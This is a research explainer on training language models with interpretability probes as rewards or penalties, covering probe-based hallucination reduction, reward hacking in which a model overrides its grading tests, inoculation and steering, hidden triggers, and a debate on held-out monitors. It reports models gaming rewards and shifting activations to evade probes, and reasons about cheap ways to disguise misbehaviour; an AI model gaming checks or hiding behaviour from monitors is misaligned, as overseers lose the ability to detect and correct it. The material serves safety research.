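∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ Jᵀ · ∂R/∂h ]

As before, each entry of J is the rate at which one activation changes with one weight. The first term uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives the same two-term rule for any average in which a parameter affects both the random draw and the value computed from it. If the reward is minus a linear probe's score, ∂R/∂h is −w, so the second term is the same push along −w that silenced the frozen probes.

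Standard reinforcement learning for language models uses only the first term. *REAL* (2026) notes that developers usually treat the reward as an external signal that doesn't depend on the model's weights. Strictly, the reward does depend on the weights when the probe reads the model they are training. Leaving out the second term is a choice, since some algorithms keep it, including one in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011).

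Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time and a harmless one otherwise. One weight, u, sets the probability of the harmful answer through a sigmoid. Another weight, c, shifts the activations against the probe's direction, and a later layer cancels the shift. The harmless answer earns 0 and the harmful one earns −(2 − c). At c = 0, the slopes of the average reward are:

| | Slope for u | Slope for c |
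|---|---|---|
| First term | −0.5 | 0 |
| Second term | 0 | 0.5 |

Training with only the first term makes harmful answers rarer and leaves c unchanged. Adding the second term would also lower the probe's score.

The same holds for any function-preserving transformation that training could make gradually, such as a rotation of the residual stream. The probability of every answer stays the same throughout the transformation, so ∇log π(y) has no component in that direction. Sampled answers therefore contribute nothing to relocation, whatever their rewards, and neither does a KL term that compares the model's outputs with the original model's.

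### How the layout can still move

The optimiser can move the layout even when the gradient doesn't point that way. In the earlier neuron, with w = 4 and a = 1, plain gradient descent keeps w² − a² at about 15. AdamW adapts the step for each weight, so at first it changes w and a by about the same amount. If both grow by 0.01, the difference rises to 15.06, which means part of the step rebalanced the neuron without affecting its function.

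Weight decay and gradient noise also rebalance the neuron. A plain gradient step of size η multiplies w² − a² by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product a · w. Because g is squared, random gradients that average to zero still shrink the difference.

These forces can move the activations that the probe reads, although they are not directed at the probe. Selecting answers can move them more systematically. Most changes to activations slightly alter some word probabilities, so they don't exactly preserve the network's function, and the policy gradient can push activations in those directions. If low-scoring answers tend to come from activations further in the direction opposite to w, making those answers more probable may also move activations in that direction on other text.

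Such a shift matters if the probe reads the model being trained. In the two-answer example, the harmful and harmless answers both earn 0 once c reaches 2, so the reward no longer discourages the harmful one.

The model can also get a high reward by writing text that the probe scores too highly. The first term reinforces any answer with a high score, whether or not the score is accurate.

### Features as rewards

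At Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims, or hallucinations. They began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. Prasad and colleagues then fitted probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's labels. The system works in five steps:

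1. A localisation probe finds the stretches of text that make factual claims.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination.
3. When that probe flags a claim, the model sees it again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response to match.
4. One probe grades retractions and another grades corrections. The system multiplies the grade by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original model gives by reading the text.
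5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. An extra term keeps corrections and retractions near a ratio of 60 to 40, because retracting is easier to learn.

During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained (the student). The reward depends on the copy's activations and not the student's, so the second term of the gradient is exactly zero and the policy gradient is the full gradient. The student can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, because rotating its residual stream or shifting its activations would not affect the score if the text stayed the same.

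After about 360 steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each flagged claim, it generated 32 responses, chose between retraction and correction by majority vote, and used the probes to pick the best remaining response. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations avoided or resolved |
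|---|---|
| The trained model writes fewer unaided | 10 |
| Retractions and corrections in the text improve what follows | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve individual errors, on net | 13 |

Only the first row measures a change in what the model writes on its own. The figure in the second row is large partly because an early correction stops the model from building on a mistake, and the correction may also make the model more cautious. Much of this effect doesn't require the training. Goodfire's web article *Features as Rewards*, which shares the paper's title, reports an in-context reduction of 24.9% with the untrained model's retractions and corrections added to its text.

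The 10% reduction doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims, since the model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original's, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. The KL divergence from the original was 10% to 20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones, so the change was only mildly targeted, and it varied a good deal between training runs.

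Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes could learn the error and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

The probes still worked on the trained model. When the grading probes read its activations instead of the frozen copy's, choosing the best of 32 responses gave about the same rates of successful correction and retraction. This comparison used one training run and tests whether the probes rank responses correctly, which they could do even if all the scores had shifted. The system for flagging claims also ran on the trained model's activations, at a fixed threshold. When responses went into the text, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations.

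Goodfire's experiment can't establish its conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations, because changing the student's representations would have earned it no reward. It does show that 360 steps of this training didn't accidentally break the probes. That wasn't guaranteed, since the scores from Bottman and Oblomkov's probe drifted across the threshold even though their reward didn't use the probe. Goodfire calls its result "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might lead a model to evade the probe.

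Probe scores are attractive as rewards because they are cheap to compute. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also use information that the model doesn't express well in words. When used to choose among 256 responses, they beat Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points.

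### A correctness probe as the only reward

A student project for a Stanford course had a much worse result. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on an arithmetic game in which it has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. After ordinary training with an exact checker, they fitted a probe at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on new problems. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

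Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model for 100 more steps with the probe's score as the only reward. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from the model before its training with the checker, the share of correct answers fell from 30% to 17%.

The model had learned to write text that resembled correct solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stock patterns, including "let me" and "step by step". In the model trained with the checker, 15% of answers contained at least three of these patterns, and answers with more of them were more often correct. After the second run, every answer contained at least three, and the number of patterns was almost unrelated to correctness. For example, when the model was asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

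This is a functional change for the worse, and it needed no gradient through the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the model's "gradient access" to the probe, but their algorithm used the score only as a number attached to each answer. They read the score from a separate copy of the model but, unlike Goodfire, replaced that copy with the latest version every round, so changes in layout could have affected later scores. The stock phrases suggest that changes in the text account for much of the change in score, though the experiment can't rule out a contribution from the layout.

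Some evidence suggests a change in layout. Before the probe training, pushing the activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than a random push did. Afterwards, it did 8 points better than the random push at one of three strengths and 5 points worse at another. These differences could be noise, since there were only 97 test cases.

The probe did no such damage when training also used the exact checker, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a properly formatted wrong one. When the reward was the checker's score times the probe's, a wrong answer could receive at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it. With this reward, the model's first answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training with the checker alone, but the difference wasn't significant in the more cautious analysis. Another run used the probe to select four of every eight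 answers for training and the checker to set their rewards, and the model's first answers were then correct 59.8% of the time.

The project covers one task, and Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe in the reward only with the smaller model, doing one run of each kind. The probe also predicted correctness well and helped to choose answers in a model three times as large. The project is still a clear example of a probe that chooses well among a model's ordinary answers but fails as a training target.

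### A benchmark for reward hacking

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested probe penalties on a behaviour that training produces. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and graded its code with a function called run_tests. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. The original model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After training without any safeguard, it cheated in 79%.

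They then fitted a linear probe to examples of this cheating and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the probe flagged an answer, without sending gradients through the probe. The model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs, although the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. The researchers also tried dropping flagged answers from training, which they call screening, and the model learned to cheat in one of three runs.

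Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less encouraging results in the larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used ten runs per method and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. They trained their main probe on general examples of deception, since developers often won't have examples of the particular trick a model will find. With a penalty from this probe, models still learned to cheat in most runs and ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

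The rewards go a long way towards explaining the difference. Code that passes the tests earns 3, code that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. Let q be the share of cheating answers that the probe catches, s the share of problems the model can solve honestly, and f the share of honest attempts that the probe wrongly flags. The average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3q

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

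An honest attempt earns more reward than cheating when 1 − q is less than s − f. By the time cheating usually began to rise sharply, the model was solving about 35% of problems. In tests before training, the deception probe caught 51% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At those rates, cheating earns about 2.0 and an honest attempt about 1.3. Another probe, fitted to examples of this cheating, caught 92% in testing. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers, cheating would earn about 0.7 and an honest attempt about 1.4. Wong and colleagues found that this probe suppressed cheating in the new experiments too.

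These averages obscure what happens on the hardest problems. If the model never solves a problem, an honest attempt gets a reward of at most 0.5, while cheating gets 0.8 even when the probe catches 90% of it. The training algorithm compares answers to the same problem, so it would still reinforce cheating on these problems. A larger penalty reduces the reward for cheating but can also outweigh the reward for programming. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs ended up producing useless answers, such as code that simply returned its input.

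The follow-up also tested whether rewards alone could move the layout. Wong and colleagues ran the original and trained models on the same answers and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. Training with the deception probe's penalty lowered the scores by an average of 0.24, with the shift concentrated around the layer that the probe read. Screening produced no such shift. They trained with AdamW and weight decay, but these would be unlikely to lower scores at that particular layer, so selection among answers is the more likely cause.

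The shift mostly came after cheating was already common, so it can't explain how the cheating began. It also doesn't always hide cheating. In one run with a lower threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of answers, although the model never learned to cheat. The probe's scores on the same text then fell, and the false alarms almost disappeared.

Screening has a different weakness. Even with perfect labels, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The labels covered only wrong answers that passed the model's own tests, so training continued to reward correct solutions that also replaced the tests. Unlike a penalty, dropping an answer doesn't discourage the model from writing it again.

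### When honest behaviour pays

The three projects differ in whether an honest answer could earn a high reward. The table includes two more tasks from Wong and colleagues' follow-up.

| Task and use of the probe | Could honesty earn more? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims, graded on a frozen copy | Yes, by retracting or correcting | 10% fewer hallucinations from the model alone |
| Arithmetic, probe as the only reward | No, if a wrong answer looked convincing | Accuracy fell by 25 points |
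| Arithmetic, probe multiplied by the checker | Yes, by solving the problem | Accuracy held up |
| Programming, penalty from a deception probe | No, on average | Most runs learned to cheat |
| Programming, penalty from a probe for this cheating | Yes, on average | No cheating in the first three runs |
| Medical advice, improved screening | Yes, if the model knew the answer | Sycophancy fell to the level without the loophole |
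| Biographies, improved screening | Yes, but only with more true details than the model learned to give | Hallucination fell by 9 points |

In the medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The correct answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. The first probe penalty had no effect because the probe detected only 18% of sycophantic answers in testing. Wong and colleagues then lowered the threshold, switched to screening and used easier questions. After these changes, the probe detected 75% of sycophantic answers, but it also flagged 48% of acceptable ones. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 points and medical accuracy by 1.2 points.

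Like Goodfire's work, the biography experiment concerns hallucination in long factual answers. Its reward counted detail twice as heavily as accuracy. Biographies padded with false details received a reward of about 2.4. The more accurate ones that the model wrote after training without this loophole would have received about 1.8. Biographies that were both detailed and correct would have received the most, but the model didn't learn to write them. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. A language model that read the text did far better, reducing hallucination by 86 points.

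Goodfire's model had an easier option, since it could admit uncertainty even when it didn't know the right answer. But Goodfire's probes were also much better. Its probe for classifying claims had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.68 for the biography probe when tested on that task. Goodfire also ran its probes on a frozen copy of the model, while Wong and colleagues ran theirs on the model being trained. The comparison can't show which of these differences explain the results.

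In the closest thing to a controlled test, Wong and colleagues changed only the difficulty of the programming problems. With no monitor, every run learned to cheat when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did when it could initially solve 49%. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems. Easier problems also reduced cheating in runs with probes and language-model judges. Extending the runs on the easiest problems from 400 to 800 steps barely changed how much the models cheated.

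## Steering and ablating activations during training

Fine-tuning data often teaches a useful skill along with a habit the developers don't want. Penalties and rewards discourage the habit by changing what training favours. Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and alter the model's activations or prompts during training. They remove the alteration when training ends, hoping the weights encode the skill without the habit.

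### Adding a trait or projecting it out

*Preventative steering*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training. It uses a *persona vector*, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy. To find it, developers prompt the model to show the trait, then prompt it to answer the same questions normally. The vector v is the average activation over the first set of answers minus the average over the second. During fine-tuning, the activation at one layer becomes

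h + ε · v

for every token, where ε sets the strength of the steering.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a written instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave out the instruction when people use the model. In one example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without the instruction.

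*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept from the activations instead. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that together represent the concept, each activation becomes

h − Q · Qᵀ · h

With the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along that direction, and subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08). The gradient passes back through the same projection, so the gradient that reaches earlier layers has no component along the removed directions, and the model has to fit the data without using them.

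### Why adding a trait can keep it out of the weights

Gradient descent changes a model's weights to reduce its error on the training data. If the added vector already makes the model produce malicious answers, the malice in that data causes less error, so training tends to change the weights less.

Suppose fitting the data requires one unit of the trait's direction. The weights supply a, the steering vector supplies ε, and the loss is (a + ε − 1)². Training moves a to 1 − ε, where the total is 1.

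| a before training | ε | Initial push on a | a after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |

With ε = 1, the weights learn nothing about the trait. With ε = 2, the vector supplies too much of it, and the weights learn to counteract the excess. In the last row, the model has already learned the trait at the start, and steering brings it to the same end point.

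A prompt's effect depends on the model. An instruction to be malicious might make an ordinary model about as malicious as the training data, which corresponds to ε = 1. When a model already matches the data, training has little to correct with or without the instruction, so the trait stays. If this simple account is right, steering should remove a trait the model already has, but prompting mostly should not.

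### Steering and prompting at matched strength

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,681 malicious answers, then had a language model score the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

To make the comparison fair, they matched the two methods by how much each interfered with learning a harmless habit. They converted every training answer to capital letters and measured how much of the capitalisation the model still learned. The model learned about half of it when each example's inoculation prompt was drawn from a bank of three, and steering came closest to that level with ε = 2.

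| Training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Both methods therefore blocked roughly half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals, along with more than half of the evil behavior. With ε = 9 or a single fixed prompt, the model learned little of either habit. Evil scores fell below 2, and only 11% and 2% of letters, respectively, were capitals.

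The results matched the prediction about traits already learned. Grant and colleagues continued training a model that already had an evil score of 91.7, using the same kind of data that had produced the score. Compared with continuing without a defence, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and the three prompts lowered it by 0.7. Stronger steering lowered it more, by up to 88.4 points at ε = 9. At each strength they tried on both, the final scores of this model and one that started with no evil were within 2.8 points of each other, similar to the last two rows of the example.

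The difference is a matter of degree. When the starting model had a milder case, with a score of 34.3, single fixed prompts lowered the score to 25.5 on average and steering lowered it to 2.1. Training without a defence also lowered it, to 30.3.

### Measuring and forcing the push on activations

Grant and colleagues also measured which way training pushes the activations. For each token in the training answers, they computed −∂L/∂h, the direction in which changing the activation would lower the loss fastest, and took its cosine with the evil vector. A positive cosine means that training pushes the activation towards evil.

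Before fine-tuning, the average cosine was 0.0122. Adding the evil vector changed it to −0.0214, while the inoculation prompts reduced it to 0.0023. A random vector of the same length created a push against its own direction but didn't reverse the push towards evil.

In a discussion of the blog post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project suggests that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data. If so, the push would become negative. The push stayed slightly positive for evil, but the prompts reversed it in a similar test on pirate speech, from 0.023 to about −0.015.

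Another common explanation, that both edits "explain away" the trait and leave the weights less to learn, fits the prompts better than it fits strong steering. It predicts that the loss should fall when the edit is present. The prompts lowered the average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36, but steering with ε = 2 raised it to 3.97. In the one-dimensional example, too, the loss rises once the vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires. In the real model, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the cosine changed sign just below that. Steering defended better at higher strengths, even as the loss rose.

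Grant and colleagues tested whether the push matters by removing the steering and altering the gradient directly. At every layer, they forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to point towards evil or away from it, or removed that component. The table shows evil scores after one pass through the data.

| Gradient along the evil vector | Malicious data | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
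| Forced away from evil | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced towards evil | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |

The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect, so the direction of the change can determine whether the model learns the trait, at least when the change is this strong. Forcing the model towards evil also lowered its coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing it either way for more than one pass made it incoherent.

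The last row of the table shows that the explanation is incomplete. With no push along the evil vector, the model still learned to be evil almost as well as before, so training can teach the trait through other directions. Removing the component raised the evil score only from 23.6 to 43.2 during steering and made no difference during inoculation. The size of the shift also doesn't predict the strength of the defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the gradient more than prompting did, but the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with prompting.

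*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines steering edits that developers build permanently into a model's weights. When later fine-tuning restored the behaviour that an edit had changed, the edit was still intact, and the models appeared to have bypassed it.

Preventative steering can also affect monitors, since a persona vector can serve as a probe direction. With the vector removed after training, the steered model's activations projected 7.0 less onto the evil vector than the original model's, even though the steered model scored 33.3 for evil and the original scored 0. If the same shift occurs when the model writes its own answers, a monitor with a fixed threshold would be less likely to flag the more malicious model. Training would then have concealed the trait from the monitor, although the loss included no penalty on a probe. A refit probe might still work, as in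 the earlier example of a constant shift.

### Whether the trait is absent or tied to a cue

If a model scores low on a trait after developers remove the edit, it may not have learned the trait, or it may have learned to show the trait only when the edit or something similar is present.

Unrelated vectors and prompts mostly failed to defend the models, which suggests that a consistent cue is not enough by itself. Models that Grant and colleagues trained with a random vector kept 98% of the undefended evil score, and those trained with a sycophancy vector kept 95%. Random prompts left 97% of the score and neutral prompts left 95%. Sycophancy prompts left 66% on average, but results varied widely between prompts.

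Other results do suggest a cue. When the malicious training answers were in capitals, a single instruction to write in capitals, which doesn't mention evil, cut the evil score to 18% of its usual level. A single evil instruction cut capitalisation to 2% of its usual level. Apparently, a fixed prompt that accounts for one habit in the data can keep the model from learning the other as a general habit. Banks of three prompts were more selective. The capitals bank left the evil score at 80% of its usual level.

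The scores also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Grant and colleagues had trained all these models with "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. The defended models had learned some evil but showed it mainly in the context where they had learned it. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would think that either defence had worked almost completely.

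Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for such effects in seven setups. Irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some of the traits in the data in one setup, but made the traits generalise better in another. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings often restored the wanted trait, but in most setups it also restored the unwanted one. Even training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another could reduce misbehaviour. Riché and Warncke conclude that cues explain part of the benefit in at least some cases, but they couldn't determine how much, and they ran each condition only once.

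A user can't add a steering vector to a model through a chat window, but they can easily type something that resembles an inoculation prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of harmless data and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When they asked its name in the format of those 90 examples, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers.

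When the inoculation prompt was restored, the models that had passed this test gave the name almost every time. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", they gave it between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. In some runs, they gave it even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it triggered the behaviour.

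Training on a model's own answers also helped in one case. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. After training, the same prompt led the model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With the self-written answers, harmless or opposite prompts produced no misaligned answers. The reduction didn't occur in every model they tried.

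Safety tests cover only some of the contexts a model will encounter, so they can miss a trait tied to an untested context. This can happen without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Cues that suggest a test environment can also raise misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers inoculated a model with prompts about a made-up kind of environment. Its misalignment rate on one set of questions later rose from 0.21 to 0.38 with a "sandbox" cue and to 0.51 with a "quarantine" cue.

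Developers can reduce this dependence by showing the model what to do without the cue. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside the 5% of training examples that had the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They gave these examples varied ordinary prompts, repeated the examples until they made up 25% of training, and inoculated the rest. Compared with standard inoculation, the unwanted trait appeared less often in all six setups under prompts that didn't ask for it, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. The method depends on clean examples, since the unwanted trait spread more when the researchers mixed in answers that had it.

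### How ablation and adapters compare

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared all three edits with a KL penalty and a method of their own. They first train an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of added weights, to produce only the unwanted trait. They freeze it and attach it to the model while training a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

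They tested nine combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, on models from five families. For ablation, they compared activations with and without the inoculation adapter and, at each of three layers, found the five directions that accounted for most of the difference. A language model then decided which of these directions represented the unwanted trait. The original method instead looks for directions in how fine-tuning on the task data changes the activations.

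Among the existing methods, steering and prompting offered the best average compromise between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Ablation did less well, and the KL penalty did worst. The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than steering or prompting. Gated versions, which let training turn the adapter up or down for each token, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how large any of these advantages were.

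Ablation may have worked less well because the model could still learn the trait through directions the researchers had not removed. Grant and colleagues' model did this when they removed the gradient along the evil vector, although they did not change the activations and blocked only one direction per layer.

Prompts did poorly when they couldn't bring out the trait. Riché and colleagues tested this with hate speech that the model refused to write, sycophancy in a model without chat training, and a cipher the model didn't know. Ablation did slightly better than prompting in these three setups, steering worked in two, and adapters worked in all three. In the cipher test, every training answer was in enciphered French. With an adapter that supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in plain French, although it never saw a plain French word during training.

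Riché and colleagues then looked for unexpected triggers in three of their setups. After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait returned under system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure or shared its keywords. They found no new triggers for the basic adapter, a few weak ones for one gated version and several clear ones for the other. They reached similar conclusions in a longer version of the test that included steering and ablation.

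A prompt can't restore an adapter or steering vector once developers discard it, but other cues in the context, such as the system prompt in Grant and colleagues' experiment, might still bring out the trait. An adapter for an unrelated trait also reduced both traits somewhat, which suggests that the model had partly tied them to the adapter's presence. In two of the setups, an automated auditor searched for harmful triggers over 20 conversations with each model. The prompts it found didn't make the adapter-trained models significantly more harmful than the original. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that few hidden triggers remain. Direct requests still elicited the unwanted trait after every form of inoculation.

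### Side effects on other behaviour

Keeping a bad behavior out of a model's weights doesn't teach the model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on false claims about greatest common divisors and found that inoculated models rarely both rejected the claim and gave the right answer.

Steering can also change behaviour that has little to do with the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while adding a hallucination vector. The table compares training without steering to training with the strongest steering they tried. The attack success rate is the share of one benchmark's harmful requests that the model carried out.

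| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, steered | Hallucination score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The models still hallucinated heavily but carried out far fewer harmful requests. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data had weakened refusal and steering largely counteracted this. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, too little to reveal the change.

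Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and safety tests gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5-14B, the harmfulness score fell from 67% to 61% on one test, but compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

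## Whether monitors should be kept out of training

Developers who train a model against a probe can no longer use that probe as an independent check, because they trained the model to score low on it. They need a *held-out monitor*, which is used to check the model but not to train it. Some researchers would hold out every tool that reads a model's internals. Others think this would sacrifice a promising way to shape models for the sake of protecting checks that may not yet work well.

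### The argument for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the basic objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces misaligned ones that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, also quotes a 2025 rule from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that developers should train on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on the tools that reveal how. Mowshowitz calls the alternative "the most forbidden technique" because people use those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

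The argument for keeping monitors out of training holds even if the model isn't trying to evade detection. Suppose training produces 100 different bad habits, a monitor catches 90 of them, and penalties remove those 90. The model now behaves much better, but the monitor catches none of the ten habits that remain, so a lack of alerts no longer shows that the model is free of bad habits. A held-out monitor with a 90% catch rate and unrelated blind spots would still catch about nine of the ten.

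Relocation does more harm when the penalised concept is useful. *The Story So Far*, a plain-language guide to interpretability, gives the example of training a model not to represent race, to make its hiring decisions fair. The model still has to predict text in which race matters, so training favours storing the concept elsewhere or reconstructing it from related concepts. Developers can penalise these substitutes one by one, but each penalty also damages whatever else the model uses the substitute for.

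### The argument for using internals

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training rewards a proxy for what developers want. Rewarding answers that look good also favours bad answers that look good, yet nobody proposes to ban the practice. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using activations, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons, or behaving well whether or not anyone is watching.

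Nanda defends research on using a model's internals in training, but leaves open whether developers should train frontier models this way. Nanda also expects the risk to depend on which behavior the training targets. Using internals to stop a model from adding unnecessary error handling to its code seems fairly harmless, but using them to reduce reward hacking might damage developers' ability to detect deception in general.

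Goodfire has a more ambitious goal, which it calls intentional design. Its researchers want to use interpretability to work out what a model would learn from each piece of training data, then intervene so that it learns something else. The company has a commercial interest in this debate. Critics reply that developers can't interpret everything a model learns, and that training pressure will move to the parts they don't understand.

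One commenter on Nanda's essay argued that training on outputs differs from training on internals in what developers can still check. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can check the activations that produced it. But if they train on the activations and stop seeing bad behaviour there, they have nothing further back to check, and they may just have obscured the activations.

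The same reader expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it caused concealment, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that such a demonstration would be easy to commission, but thought it would be harder to show that the damaged tools had been important. The case was easier to make for written reasoning, because anyone can read it and it is obviously useful.

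### When disguise is cheaper than good behaviour

Nanda argues that a monitor used in training only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. Another proposal is for developers to ask, before training, how far the network could disguise the relevant feature without damaging its own computation and how strongly training rewards the behaviour.

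These can be put into one comparison. Let B be the extra reward for the bad behaviour over the good one, P the penalty when the monitor detects it, and D the performance the network loses by disguising it. Relative to good behaviour, the options earn

open misbehaviour: B − P

disguised misbehaviour: B − D

Good behaviour earns the most only if B is smaller than both P and D. With B = 1 and D = 0.2, disguised misbehaviour earns 0.8 whatever the penalty, so raising P from 2 to 10 doesn't help. Reducing B to 0.1 makes good behaviour the better option. This may explain why Wong and colleagues saw less cheating when they gave their model easier problems, since honest solutions then succeeded more often.

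A frozen linear probe makes D very small, because a constant shift in the activations can evade it with almost no increase in loss. The probe would be a poor defence against something like avoiding shutdown, which helps with nearly any goal and may therefore have a large B. It might be enough for a habit that barely helps with the task. The comparison covers only the best outcome of each kind, though. Gradient descent might first find a disguise that raises the loss a lot, because it lies closer to the starting weights, or might never find one that raises it only slightly.

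### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

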